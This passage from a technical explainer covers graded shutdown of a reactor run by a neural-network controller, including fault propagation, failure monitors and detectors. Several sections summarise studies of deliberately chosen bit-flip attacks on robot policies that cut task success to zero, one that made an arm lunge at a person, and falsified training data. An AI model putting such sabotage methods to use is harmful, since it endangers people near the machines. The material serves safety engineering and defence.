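| Two valves, β = 0.05 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Two valves, β = 0.1 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| Two valves, β = 0.15 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |

If the valves fail independently, the second valve makes the function about 170 times more reliable. If one failure in ten is shared, the improvement is less than tenfold, and shared failures account for about 95% of the remaining failure probability. A third valve of the same type would do little to prevent them.

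Until recently, the oil and gas industry based its values of β mostly on expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. For shutdown valves, they counted 279 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, 68 of which were part of a common-cause event. Dividing these numbers would give a β of 24%, but they used an estimator and suggested 12%, compared with 5% in the 2013 data handbook. They also suggested raising β from 6% to 15% for process transmitters, which send temperature, pressure, level and flow readings, and from 5% to 20% for fire dampers.

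Installations varied widely around these averages, from no common-cause events in a given equipment group to a great many. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) has since updated the handbook's values with more field data. Designers should still not assume that two similar valves fail independently just because they are wired separately. At a β of 12%, about one valve failure in eight has a cause that may also have made another valve fail.

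For a learned controller, the shared part is the network itself. Two identical copies have a β of 1, so under the formula the second copy adds no benefit. Separately trained networks may share errors too. The formula is only an analogy here, because a wrong mapping has no steady failure rate.

### How machines and plants grade their stops

Machine builders grade a stop by what happens to the power. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms:

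- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings it to rest and leaves the power on.

A heavy machine keeps moving when its power is cut immediately, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people away while an axis coasts down. In a category 1 stop, the motors can brake the machine before they lose power. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a category 1 stop that uses the motors to halt the arm and cuts their power after about one second. Category 2 offers the least protection against a faulty drive, because the drive stays powered. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out as a response to danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. Universal Robots nevertheless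 includes it among the stops that its robots can initiate.

In category 1 and 2 stops, the control system must still brake the machine to rest. Schneider Electric states that the controlled stop in category 1 is not itself safety-relevant, so users should not rely on the braking as much as on the power removal that follows. A learned controller that has just sent a wrong command should not control the braking.

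A robot arm is a clear case where shutting off only some outputs fails. If the elbow stopped while the shoulder kept moving, the tool would swing off its planned path. Universal Robots' category 2 stop keeps the arm on that path while it slows, which requires all the joints to brake together. All the joints have to stop, so the only choice left is how to stop them.

Process plants grade their shutdowns by the area they affect. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the usual arrangement on Norwegian oil and gas facilities. The functions of the process shutdown system are at the lowest level and act locally. For example, one might close the inlet of a single vessel when its pressure gets too high, which amounts to a unit shutdown. The process shutdown system as a whole can stop pumps and compressors and close valves, but it does not affect the electrical supply. The emergency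 shutdown system is above it and acts on the whole facility, where it can shut down the main power and start the emergency generator. A person can trigger it by hand, and a confirmed fire or gas leak triggers it automatically.

An offshore platform's emergency shutdown (ESD) system has several levels. The highest is for abandoning the platform, followed by ESD1 and then ESD2. Each level activates the one below it, and ESD2 activates the process shutdown, so a wide response always includes the narrower ones. The level depends on how severe the event is and how far it could spread. Gas drifts, and a spark anywhere in its path can ignite it, so shutting off only the leaking unit would leave ignition sources elsewhere running.

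Operators can also escalate to an emergency shutdown if a process shutdown fails to stop a rise in pressure. This works only if the cause of the first failure does not also disable the emergency shutdown. Lundteigen describes a compromise for valves that both systems share. Each system has its own solenoid, a small electrical valve that releases the air or hydraulic pressure holding the main valve open, so the emergency system can still close the main valve if the other solenoid fails. Neither system can close a main valve that has seized.

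A second attempt also takes time. Suppose the reactor's narrow response needs 45 seconds to show whether it has worked, and the full response needs another 60 seconds, for a total of 105 seconds, or 1.75 minutes. At a starting rate of 1.5 K a minute, the reactor takes 2.2 minutes to go from the trip point to the limit, so there is time for both. At 2 K a minute, it takes only about 1.6 minutes, and the controller would have to go straight to the full response.

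### What a needless stop costs

The main reason to accept the extra conditions of a narrow response is that stopping everything has drawbacks, and safety systems sometimes act when nothing is wrong. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes a spurious operation, in which one component acts without need, from a spurious trip, in which a whole safety function does so, and from a spurious shutdown, in which part or all of the process stops. Broken parts are not the only cause. For example, a flame detector may react to reflected sunlight or a welder's torch (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, teaching slides).

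A needless shutdown loses production. Stopping and starting also stresses equipment, and the restart has its own hazards. Repeated false alarms make operators trust the system less, so they may hesitate when an alarm is real. The needless action can itself be dangerous, as when an airbag inflates in front of a driver on a clear road, or when the outlet valve of an oil and gas separator closes while fluid is still flowing in.

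Sources differ over how to classify needless stops. IEC 61508 classes them as safe failures, on the assumption that they put the equipment into its safe state. OREDA, the offshore industry's reliability database, classes them as critical because they interrupt production. The IEC's view is reasonable for equipment that can safely stand idle, but it fits the reactor less well. A needless full stop at 70 °C closes the feed and opens the coolant fully, so the unreacted material already in the vessel starts to cool. If the reaction rate halves with every 10 °C drop, the reaction runs at an eighth of its normal speed by 40 °C, and most of that material remains unreacted. An operator who then switches on the heater and reopens the feed adds more reactant to it, and all of it can react as the batch warms up. The 240 MJ limit was meant to prevent this build-up.

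Some of these trips result from fail-safe design. Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016), in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, point out that equipment built to shut down when a component fails or power is lost will also interrupt normal operation. Adding detectors increases the number of spurious trips. If any one of *n* detectors can trip the plant, faulty detectors cause spurious trips *n* times as often as a single detector would. Suppose each of the reactor's four outputs has a detector that raises a false alarm once in ten years. If any alarm stops everything, the reactor has a needless full stop every two and a half years. If each alarm shuts off only its own output, there are just as many false alarms, but one on the heater causes very little disruption.

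Engineers can also reduce needless trips by requiring detectors to agree, instead of narrowing the shutdown. If three detectors monitor the same hazard and each gives one false alarm in ten years, letting any one of them trip the plant causes a needless trip about every three years. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts this to about one in a hundred years, assuming a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause and repairs take a day. Nearly all the remaining needless trips come from shared causes. The system can still trip on a real hazard if one detector has failed. For the ordinary high-temperature trip, voting is a better answer to false alarms than a narrower shutdown because it keeps the full response and does not require anyone to decide which output is at fault. However, it requires several detectors that can recognise the hazard and do not all make the same mistake, which is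 harder to arrange when the hazard is a plausible but wrong command from a neural network.

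## Why can one error in a learned controller affect many outputs?

A learned controller usually computes all its commands from the same intermediate values, so an error in one of these values changes every command that depends on it. Giving the output channels separate wires and modules doesn't prevent this, because the error spreads in the network's arithmetic, before the commands reach the channels.

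### From one feature to four commands

The early layers of a network turn the measurements into a list of numbers, *h*, which engineers call features. The last layer computes the joint command *u* from them:

*u* = *Wh* + *b*.

Here *W* is a table of weights with a row for each output and a column for each feature, and *b* is a list of fixed offsets. If the features are off by δ*h*, the commands are off by δ*u* = *W*δ*h*. An error of size ε in feature *j* alone changes output *i* by *W*ᵢⱼε, so it affects every output whose weight on that feature isn't zero.

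Suppose the reactor's network had only two features, and let each command run from 0 (closed or off) to 1 (fully open or full power). Both features should be 0.5, but an error raises the first to 0.9, so δ*h* = (0.4, 0).

| Output | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Offset | Right command | Shift | Actual command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed valve | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.40 | +0.32 | 0.72 |
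| Coolant valve | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Heater | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Agitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.24 | 0.84 |

One wrong number gives the reactor more reactant, less cooling and more heat, yet every command stays within its permitted range. An error of the same size in the second feature would shift the commands by 0.04, 0.24, −0.28 and 0.08. The feed would hardly change and the vessel would run too cold, which would waste a batch but be much less dangerous.

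Errors in both features can cancel out in one output, so a correct output doesn't mean that the features behind it are correct. If the first feature is 0.05 too high and the second 0.4 too low, the feed command is still right (0.8 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0), but the coolant command falls by 0.265 and the heater command rises by 0.295. In each row of the table, the two errors cancel only at one ratio, and that ratio is different for all four rows, so any error in these two features shifts at least three of the four outputs.

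In the larger network described earlier, which has 64 features, an error could in principle shift only one of the four outputs. For that to happen, errors in several features would have to cancel out in the weighted sums for the other three outputs, or the error would have to be in a single feature whose weights for those three outputs are all zero. Ordinary training seldom produces weights of exactly zero.

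An error in an earlier layer usually spreads before it reaches the features, because each unit feeds all the units in the next layer. Some errors disappear on the way. Many networks use a function that outputs zero for any negative sum, so an error that changes a unit's sum from −1.2 to −0.8 doesn't change its output.

Other steps spread the error further. Large networks often rescale their features between layers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Take four features with the values 1, −1, 1 and −1, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a fault changes the first to 9, the mean becomes 2 and the standard deviation about 4.1. Rescaling then turns the other three into −0.73, −0.24 and −0.73 instead of −1, 1 and −1, so the third feature changes sign although it was correct before the rescaling.

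*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in an agent that plays Minecraft. The agent has a language model that plans and a smaller network that controls its movements. Errors shifted the mean in the planner from 5.36 to 9.93 because a few of its features are normally far larger than the rest. In the controller, whose features are more even in size, the spread rose only from 7.05 to 7.21.

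### Where the error comes from

The shift in the table could have several causes. Some have a definite location, but that does not mean their effects do.

| Cause | Can an engineer point to it? | Does the effect stay in one output? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Not in the controller, since no part has failed | Usually not |
| Wrong generalisation | No, it lies in many weights together | Usually not |
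| Corrupted sensor | Yes, the sensor or its wiring | Usually not |
| Manipulated training data | In the data, if someone finds the bad records; not in the trained network | Usually not |
| Hardware fault | Yes, a memory cell or circuit | Only if it hits something that one output alone uses |

The corroded thermometer can produce the error in the table. If the first feature falls by 1/30 for every degree the measured temperature rises, and the second does not depend on temperature, then a thermometer that reads 62 °C in a vessel at 74 °C raises the first feature by 12/30, or 0.4. All four commands are wrong until an electrician replaces the thermometer. Hand-written logic has the same weakness wherever several outputs use one thermometer, but an engineer can read in the program which outputs use it.

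Ordinary wear can produce unfamiliar inputs. For example, mineral scale can build up on the cooling jacket, so that a high coolant flow removes little heat. If the training data contains no batch with this problem, the network still computes features for that combination of flow and temperature, but nothing in training made them suitable.

Wrong generalisation can occur even when the individual measurements look ordinary. *FLARE* (2026) describes robot policies (learned controllers that choose a robot's movements) whose commands depend too heavily on the position of the arm. If the arm is where it would normally put an object down, the policy may make the movements for placing an object it never picked up. The reactor could have a similar problem if, in every training batch, the temperature was under control whenever coolant flow was high. The network might then open the feed whenever the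 flow is high, even if the cause is an overheating vessel. The mistake lies in a relationship between many weights, none of which has changed since training.

Errors in one output's training data also affect the other outputs. Suppose someone falsifies the feed commands in some recordings but not the coolant, heater or agitator commands. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's commands and the recorded ones. It passes the feed error back to each feature in proportion to the feed valve's weight on it, which is 0.8 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. This changes the layers that compute those features, and the other three outputs use the same features.

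*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) reports how corrupted training data affected task success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. After standard training, noise in the recorded actions lowered success by 5.1 percentage points, cutting recordings short lowered it by 6.7, and wrong labels lowered it by 3.5. All the forms of corruption together lowered it by 12.9 points, and by 17.8 on a set of kitchen tasks. A training method that gives less weight to suspicious samples roughly halved the losses from combined corruption. An attacker who chose the false records carefully might do more damage than these general forms of corruption. A success rate also doesn't show which commands went wrong.

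Hardware faults have the most exact location, down to a single bit, but their effects vary widely with the bit's position and the value stored in memory. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024), a survey of models on board satellites, gives an example where one flipped bit turns 12.38 into about 53 billion, but most single flips in its tests on image models had a negligible effect. *TreeFI* (2026) reports that flipping the same bit in the same layer of an image classifier could leave its accuracy almost unchanged or reduce it sharply, depending on the value before the flip.

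Storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers rules out the astronomical values. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that scales each row separately so that its largest weight is stored as 127. Flipping one bit can change a stored number by at most 128 steps. The largest weight in the feed valve's row is 0.8, so one flip can change a weight there by at most about 0.81. With the features at 0.5, that can still move the feed command by 0.4.

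### Faults that stay in one output

A fault in one row of the last layer directly changes only one command. On the 8-bit scale, the feed valve's weight of 0.1 on the second feature is stored as 16. If a fault flips the bit worth 64, the stored number becomes 80 and the weight becomes about 0.50, which raises the feed command from 0.40 to 0.60. The other three commands do not change because they come from other rows.

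How often one error affects several outputs depends on how much of the network they share. In the reactor's full network, each of the four outputs has 64 weights and one offset of its own, or 260 numbers in all. If a fault is equally likely to hit any of the network's 708 adjustable numbers, it has a 37% chance of hitting one that affects only a single output. Adding a second middle layer of 64 units raises the total to 4,868, but the outputs still have only 260 numbers of their own, so the chance falls to about 5%.

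One physical event can damage several neighbouring bits. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) models a radiation strike as a run of flipped bits in weights stored row by row. About a third of the simulated strikes flip more than one bit, and the average is 2.65. In a row of 64 eight-bit weights, such a run would cross into the next output's row only about 3 times in 1,000. If the memory stored the weights column by column, neighbouring weights would belong to different outputs, so one strike could more easily damage several outputs.

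This confinement also depends on the last layer's result going straight to the actuators. Some robot policies use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines the whole joint command in several steps (ten in π0, one of the policies that Gao and colleagues tested). Each step takes the previous version of the command as an input, so an error from one row of the last layer can enter the shared layers at the next step and reach other outputs.

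### The plant can spread an error too

Even if the network's arithmetic confines an error to one output, the error can reach the others through the plant. The wrong command changes the plant's state, the sensors measure the change, and the network adjusts all its outputs in response.

When the flipped bit opens the feed valve 0.20 too far, the extra reactant eventually warms the vessel by 3 °C, which lowers the first feature by 0.1. The feed command then falls by 0.08, the coolant command rises by 0.05, the heater command falls by 0.03 and the agitator command falls by 0.06. All four commands have changed, although only one weight is damaged. Three of these changes are the network's normal response to a real rise in temperature. An engineer who looked only at the four commands would have trouble telling this case from an error in a shared feature.

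Let the matrix *G* describe how the measurements respond to small changes in the commands, and let the matrix *J* describe how the commands respond to small changes in the measurements. A small command error δ*u* then changes the commands by a further *JG*δ*u*. Even if δ*u* has only one nonzero entry, *JG*δ*u* will usually have four.

A broken actuator starts the same process. According to *CAPABLE* (2026), the fault changes how a robot moves in response to a command, but the policy receives no signal that anything has broken. It has to rely on the effects that appear in its measurements.

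In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models cope with a faulty robot joint. Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers altered one joint of a simulated seven-joint arm and left the two models they tested unchanged. One of the models, π0.5, completed 96.6% of the LIBERO tasks with a healthy arm. With one joint locked, it completed 48.4% on average, ranging from 0% to 86.9% depending on the joint.

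A locked joint can put an object out of reach, so some of that loss is not due to the policy. The friction tests are more informative because the tasks stayed physically possible. Raising one joint's friction 300-fold still cut average success to 55.1%. In another test, the researchers locked a joint for a number of steps, then released it and let the policy finish with a healthy arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy succeeded. By then neither the arm nor the network had a fault, but the earlier fault in one joint had left the arm far from the positions the policy normally encountered, so the policy was receiving unfamiliar inputs.

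Knowing the location of the fault wasn't enough to repair the damage. Jo and colleagues gave a conventional correction method the exact joint that was locked, and average success was only 46.8%. A trained correction that used the arm's recent movements raised it to 55.2%. The policy outputs movements of the robot's hand, which other software translates into joint movements, so a joint is not exactly an output channel.

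The result matters for graded shutdown because a passivated output resembles a locked joint. It is another reason to test the network in simulation with some outputs held at their fail-safe values.

### What fault-injection experiments found

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers deliberately damage a working system and record what happens. In the largest recent set of such results on robot policies, Gao and colleagues flipped bits in the stored weights of networks with roughly 3 to 7 billion weights. One of these networks, OpenVLA-OFT, ends in exactly the layer *u* = *Wh* + *b*. After 300 random flips, its commands differed from the originals by only about 0.004, compared with a typical command size of 0.80. Three flips chosen for their effect on the commands changed them by 0.83.

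A related policy picks each command from 256 levels. Three chosen flips reduced its success rate on one LIBERO suite from 88% to zero in 50 trials, while 300 random flips left it at about 90% on average over five repeats. The chosen flips made only a modest difference at each step, but the differences built up over about 200 steps. On a physical arm, the π0.5 policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials when unaltered, in 16 of 20 after changes equivalent to 100 random flips, and in none after 100 chosen ones.

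Tests with random bit flips better represent faults from wear or radiation, and they suggest that most such faults have little effect. Tests with deliberately chosen flips indicate what sabotage could do and how bad a rare accidental fault could be. Even one harmful fault in 1,000 may be too many for a safety function, and the tests with random flips are too small to rule out a rare serious fault.

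Most of these figures combine all the commands into a single distance, or record only whether the robot completed its task. In one test that measured the outputs separately, Gao and colleagues found that three chosen flips reversed the gripper command on 99% of steps but changed the arm's commands by only about 0.003. So even in a network with shared layers, an error can strongly affect one output and barely change the others. The test used recorded observations, so the wrong gripper command could not affect the policy's later inputs.

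How long an error lasts also matters. Xie and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of the Minecraft agent's calculations and repeated each trial at least 100 times. The controller's success rate began to fall noticeably at an error rate of about one bit in 10,000, and the planner's at about one bit in 50 million. The controller computes a new action at every step, so it can often correct a bad one, whereas one bad plan can misdirect many steps. The researchers recorded success and the number of steps, but not how much each output shifted.

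Wan, Anwar and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), when they injected faults into policies for a grid maze and a simulated drone. In the maze, a fault lasting one step had a negligible effect on success, but a fault that stayed in memory did much more damage. In the drone's network, the early layers tolerated faults better because later operations often discarded the faulty values. The last layer was the most vulnerable, since it directly determines the action. The study measured success rates and distances flown before a collision. The drone's network has 25 outputs, but each is a score for a different move and the drone carries out only one, so the experiment couldn't show a fault driving several actuators at once.

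A fault can spread beyond one machine if several machines share a policy. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) studied 12 simulated agents that each trained a copy of a policy. Each agent sent its copy to a server, which averaged the copies and returned the result. A fault in the server did more harm than a fault in one agent's copy, because it reached every agent without being diluted by averaging. By the end of training each copy counts for about a twelfth of the average, so an error of 0.12 in one weight of one copy becomes an error of about 0.01 in that weight in all twelve.

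*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct physical demonstration, in which hardware faults in the computer running a learned policy made a real robot arm lunge towards a person.

Most of the other experiments simulate faults in software, so they are easy to repeat thousands of times but provide little evidence of how often faults occur in practice. Even results from real hardware may not apply to other devices. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that fault rates measured on reprogrammable chips do not translate directly to finished commercial accelerators, because faults enter the two kinds of hardware in different ways.

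An engineer planning a graded shutdown would want a table showing how much each fault shifts each output. Jo, Xie and their colleagues report task performance instead, as does the 2021 navigation study, and the gripper test covers only one chosen attack. For a network as small as the reactor's, engineers could produce the table themselves. If all 708 numbers have eight bits, there are 5,664 possible single-bit flips. Trying each one in 1,000 plant states takes fewer than six million runs of the network, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. The table would cover hardware faults in the stored numbers, but not unfamiliar inputs or wrong generalisation, which cannot be listed in the same way.

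### Networks with separate parts

A network doesn't have to share all its features. Suppose the feed valve and heater use one set, *h*₁, and the coolant valve and agitator use another, *h*₂, with no connections between the layers that compute them. The last layer then has the form

*u*₁ = *W*₁*h*₁ + *b*₁ and *u*₂ = *W*₂*h*₂ + *b*₂,

and an error in *h*₁ cannot reach the coolant or agitator through the arithmetic. Both parts may still read the same thermometer, learn from the same bad records and act on the same vessel. Completely separate networks would have the same limits.

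Some robot controllers already include a separate network that can change only some of the outputs. Jo and colleagues train a correction network that adjusts only three of the policy's seven outputs, those that move the hand through space. The correction network in *CAPABLE* can change six outputs by at most 0.1 each, on a scale from −1 to 1, and cannot change the gripper command. An engineer therefore knows in advance which commands an error in either network can alter directly. Both networks are meant to help a robot cope with damaged joints, not to contain errors, and in both cases the large policy still computes all seven outputs together.

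Using separate networks helps less when one network's output is another's input. The Minecraft agent's planner and controller are separate networks, but the planner chooses the controller's task, so a planning error affects everything the controller does.

Engineers can try to find separate parts in an existing network instead of building one in parts. This is simple in the last layer, because each column of *W* shows which outputs use the corresponding feature. In earlier layers, they can change a value and measure the effect on each command, but the effect depends on the plant's state, because different measurements activate different units.

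Gao and colleagues used a related calculation to find the weights that would do the most damage if corrupted. In the policy that chooses among 256 levels, the worst three flips were all in one early layer. Protecting that layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, kept success at 80% after three new flips chosen elsewhere, and at 60% after 100 flips. Protecting about as many weights chosen at random left success at 10% after three flips. For π0, protecting 14% of the part that generates the actions didn't stop the attack.

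These experiments show that at least some control networks are especially sensitive to damage in one layer. But that layer is an early one that contributes to the whole joint command. Protecting it makes the policy harder to break, but doesn't help an engineer decide which output to shut off when something else goes wrong. For that, the engineer would need to find parts of the network that affect only the feed valve, and check that this is still true when the reactor is overheating.

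## Can a monitor tell which outputs to distrust?

A monitor usually can't tell which outputs to distrust if one neural network computes all of them. Many monitors can detect that something is wrong, but finding where it is wrong (attribution) takes more information. Shutting off only some outputs requires both detection and attribution, as well as evidence that the outputs left in service are right. That evidence is harder to get than evidence that one output is wrong.

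### Tracing a fault in the plant

Control engineers trace faults with residuals. A residual is a measured value minus a model's prediction, *r* = *y* − *ŷ*, and it stays near zero while everything works. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) points out that this requires redundancy in the model, meaning two ways to arrive at the same quantity. According to the survey *Structural Systems Theory* (2020), residuals should be designed to be unaffected by the controller's commands and ordinary disturbances, and each should respond only to certain faults.

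The set of residuals that a fault disturbs is its signature. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) arranges the signatures in a table of ones and zeros, and the monitor looks for the signature that matches what it observes. The reactor could have four residuals. Two compare the measured feed and coolant flows with the commanded ones. The third, a heat balance, compares the measured temperature change with the change calculated from those flows, and the fourth compares the readings of two thermometers.

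| Fault | Feed flow | Coolant flow | Heat balance | Thermometer pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed valve stuck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coolant valve stuck | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale in the cooling jacket | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Main thermometer wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed flow meter wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the second thermometer, jacket scale would have the same signature as a wrong main thermometer, and no computation could distinguish them. Simultaneous faults are harder to identify. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) notes that a combined signature helps only if it differs from every single-fault signature. Here, a stuck feed valve together with jacket scale has the same signature as a wrong feed flow meter.

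The size of each residual carries more information than a one or a zero, but it can't always identify the faulty channel. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that at any plant state where a channel's fault signature depends linearly on the others, no fixed linear residual can isolate that channel. A monitor may therefore be able to trace a fault to an actuator in one operating condition but not in another. For instance, the vessel's temperature provides little information about the coolant valve when the vessel is as cold as the cooling water.

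The table has a more basic gap when the controller is learned, because the four residuals test whether the plant follows its commands, not whether the commands are right. If the network wrongly commands the feed valve fully open and the valve opens, the flow matches the command and the temperature rises as the heat balance predicts, so all four residuals stay at zero.

### An error with no output to blame

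A monitor needs its own estimate of the right command to detect a wrong one. Suppose a simple reference model estimates all four commands, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1. At one moment the network's commands differ from these estimates by 0.32 for the feed, −0.20 for the coolant, 0.12 for the heater and 0.24 for the agitator. These are the shifts that one wrong feature caused earlier.

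If the monitor allows each output a deviation of 0.35, none of them raises an alarm. A joint test adds up the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations:

*T* = (0.32² + 0.20² + 0.12² + 0.24²) / 0.1² = 21.4.

If the network were right and the reference model's errors followed a normal distribution, *T* would follow a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. It would exceed 18.5 once in 1,000 checks, so a value of 21.4 raises an alarm. The separate limits would raise false alarms more often, because the reference model's errors alone would push at least one output past 0.35 about once in 540 checks.

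To look for a single faulty output, the monitor can leave out each one in turn and test whether the other three look normal.

| Output left out | Statistic for the other three |
| --- | --- |
| Feed valve | 11.2 |
| Agitator | 15.7 |
| Coolant valve | 17.4 |
| Heater | 20.0 |

With three outputs, ordinary errors exceed 7.8 once in 20 checks and 11.3 once in 100. The feed valve is the best single suspect, but it explains the data poorly. If the same deviations persist, averaging two checks doubles every suspect's figure, and even the lowest, 22.4, is far above the one-in-1,000 limit of 16.3. The monitor can then rule out every explanation that involves only one output. If it had acted only on the largest deviation, it would have closed the feed and left the coolant valve too far closed and the heater too high.

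An engineer who knows the network's weights can have the monitor trace the error to the first feature, because the four deviations are in the same proportions as the weights on that feature. But the feature affects all four outputs, so even an accurate diagnosis requires a response that covers all four. In the larger network with 64 features, the diagnosis would also be doubtful. If the weights pointed in random directions, about seven features would fit these deviations at the 5% level.

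Showing that an output is sound takes longer than showing that it is faulty. Suppose only the feed had exceeded its limit, but the coolant command was 0.20 too low. A limit of 0.35 would catch the coolant error in only about 7% of checks. Detecting a steady error of 0.1, with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss, takes about 24 independent checks. At one check a second, that is a quarter of the 1.6 minutes the reactor's safety function has after the trip point. More checks would not remove a constant bias in the reference model.

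The threshold also has to suit how often the monitor checks. At one check a second, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 checks means a false alarm every 17 minutes. To reduce that to one every ten years, the threshold would have to be about 45, and the example would reach it only after three checks with the same deviations.

All these figures assume independent errors. If the reference model reads a thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of 3 °C, and its commands respond to temperature as the network's do, then its four errors share a component with the same pattern as the deviations. Accounting for this shared component lowers *T* from 21.4 to 9.2, a value that ordinary errors exceed about once in 18 checks. If the network reads the same thermometer and that thermometer is faulty, both sets of commands are wrong in the same way and the deviations may vanish.

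### Checks on the commands themselves

A range limit needs no reference model. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, monitored a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. They combined a range check on its output with rules about time, so that brief errors raise no alarm but a large heading error lasting more than about 10 seconds does. They chose the limits from simulated runs. Almost every run strayed more than 30 feet from the centre line, and about half strayed more than 40, so a tight limit would have raised alarms constantly.

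In the reactor, all four wrong commands are within range, so a range limit would miss them. A rate limit would catch the feed command if it jumped from 0.40 to 0.72 in one step, but not if it changed gradually as the thermometer drifted over several weeks. An alarm from either limit identifies a bad command but doesn't show whether the cause is in the weights that only that output uses or in the shared part of the network.

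A physical consistency check tests whether commands make physical sense together. Suppose, ignoring the heater, that a feed command of 0.40 releases 200 kW, a coolant command of 0.50 removes 200 kW, and both effects are proportional to the command. The wrong commands, 0.72 for feed and 0.30 for coolant, would then release 360 kW once the extra reactant reacts, but remove only 120 kW. The 240 kW surplus would warm the vessel by 1.8 °C a minute. A rule that rejects any surplus above 50 kW would catch the error before the temperature changes.

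The rule can't be used to tell whether the feed or the coolant command is wrong. But closing the feed removes the source of the surplus in either case, so the engineer can choose that response based on the plant's needs without knowing which command is wrong. The agitator doesn't appear in the rule, so the rule provides no evidence about it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain commands

Other monitors test whether the network is in a situation that it can handle. Recorded training runs are mostly successful, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, treat a failure as a departure from the patterns in good runs. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare several ways to measure such a departure:

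- A distance or density score is high when the measurements are far from those in normal operation.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, tends to reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly.
- A prediction model estimates the next measurements from the current ones and the command, and a large error raises the score.
- An ensemble is a set of models trained on different samples of the data, and their disagreement is the score.

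Each method reduces the whole situation to one number. An engineer can sometimes find which measurement contributed most to it, but that measurement usually influences every command. Ensembles of controllers are a more promising way to identify which outputs to distrust, because an engineer can compare the controllers' commands for each output. If five networks give similar coolant commands but feed commands from 0.2 to 0.8, the feed command is uncertain. The similar coolant commands are weaker evidence that the coolant command is right, since networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

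### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from a sample of good runs, without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used 19 good runs for each task and set that task's threshold at the highest score in any of them. If a new good run is of the same kind, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability that the new run raises a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

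By the same reasoning, the reactor's engineers would need 999 good batches to limit false alarms to one batch in 1,000. Separate thresholds for the four outputs, each with a 5% limit, could together raise an alarm in up to 20% of good batches. Lowering each limit to 1.25% brings the total back to 5%, but requires at least 79 good batches instead of 19.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) state in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a similar guarantee for missed failures would require failure data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the guarantee also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information. A reactor whose jacket has collected scale since calibration no longer meets this condition, even if the network still controls it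 well.

Römer and colleagues set their conformal thresholds for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the monitor raised an alarm in 16% of successful runs. A likely reason is that the test runs included altered scenes in which the robot still succeeded.

### How well failure detectors work

Huang and colleagues tested their detector on four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot. The detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes over a short series of commands, then scores how unusual the resulting view is. Römer and colleagues combined a score for unfamiliar camera images with a score for uncertain movements, in three simulated and two real tasks.

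| Experiment | Alarm rule | Failures detected | Good runs with a false alarm | Average time of the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Unusual change in the wrist-camera view | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 s after the failure began |
| Huang and colleagues | Disagreement among three controllers | 32.2% | 2.5% | Not stated on its own |
| Römer and colleagues | Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way through the allowed time |
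| Römer and colleagues | Both scores high, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% of the way through |
| Römer and colleagues | Either score high, conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% of the way through |

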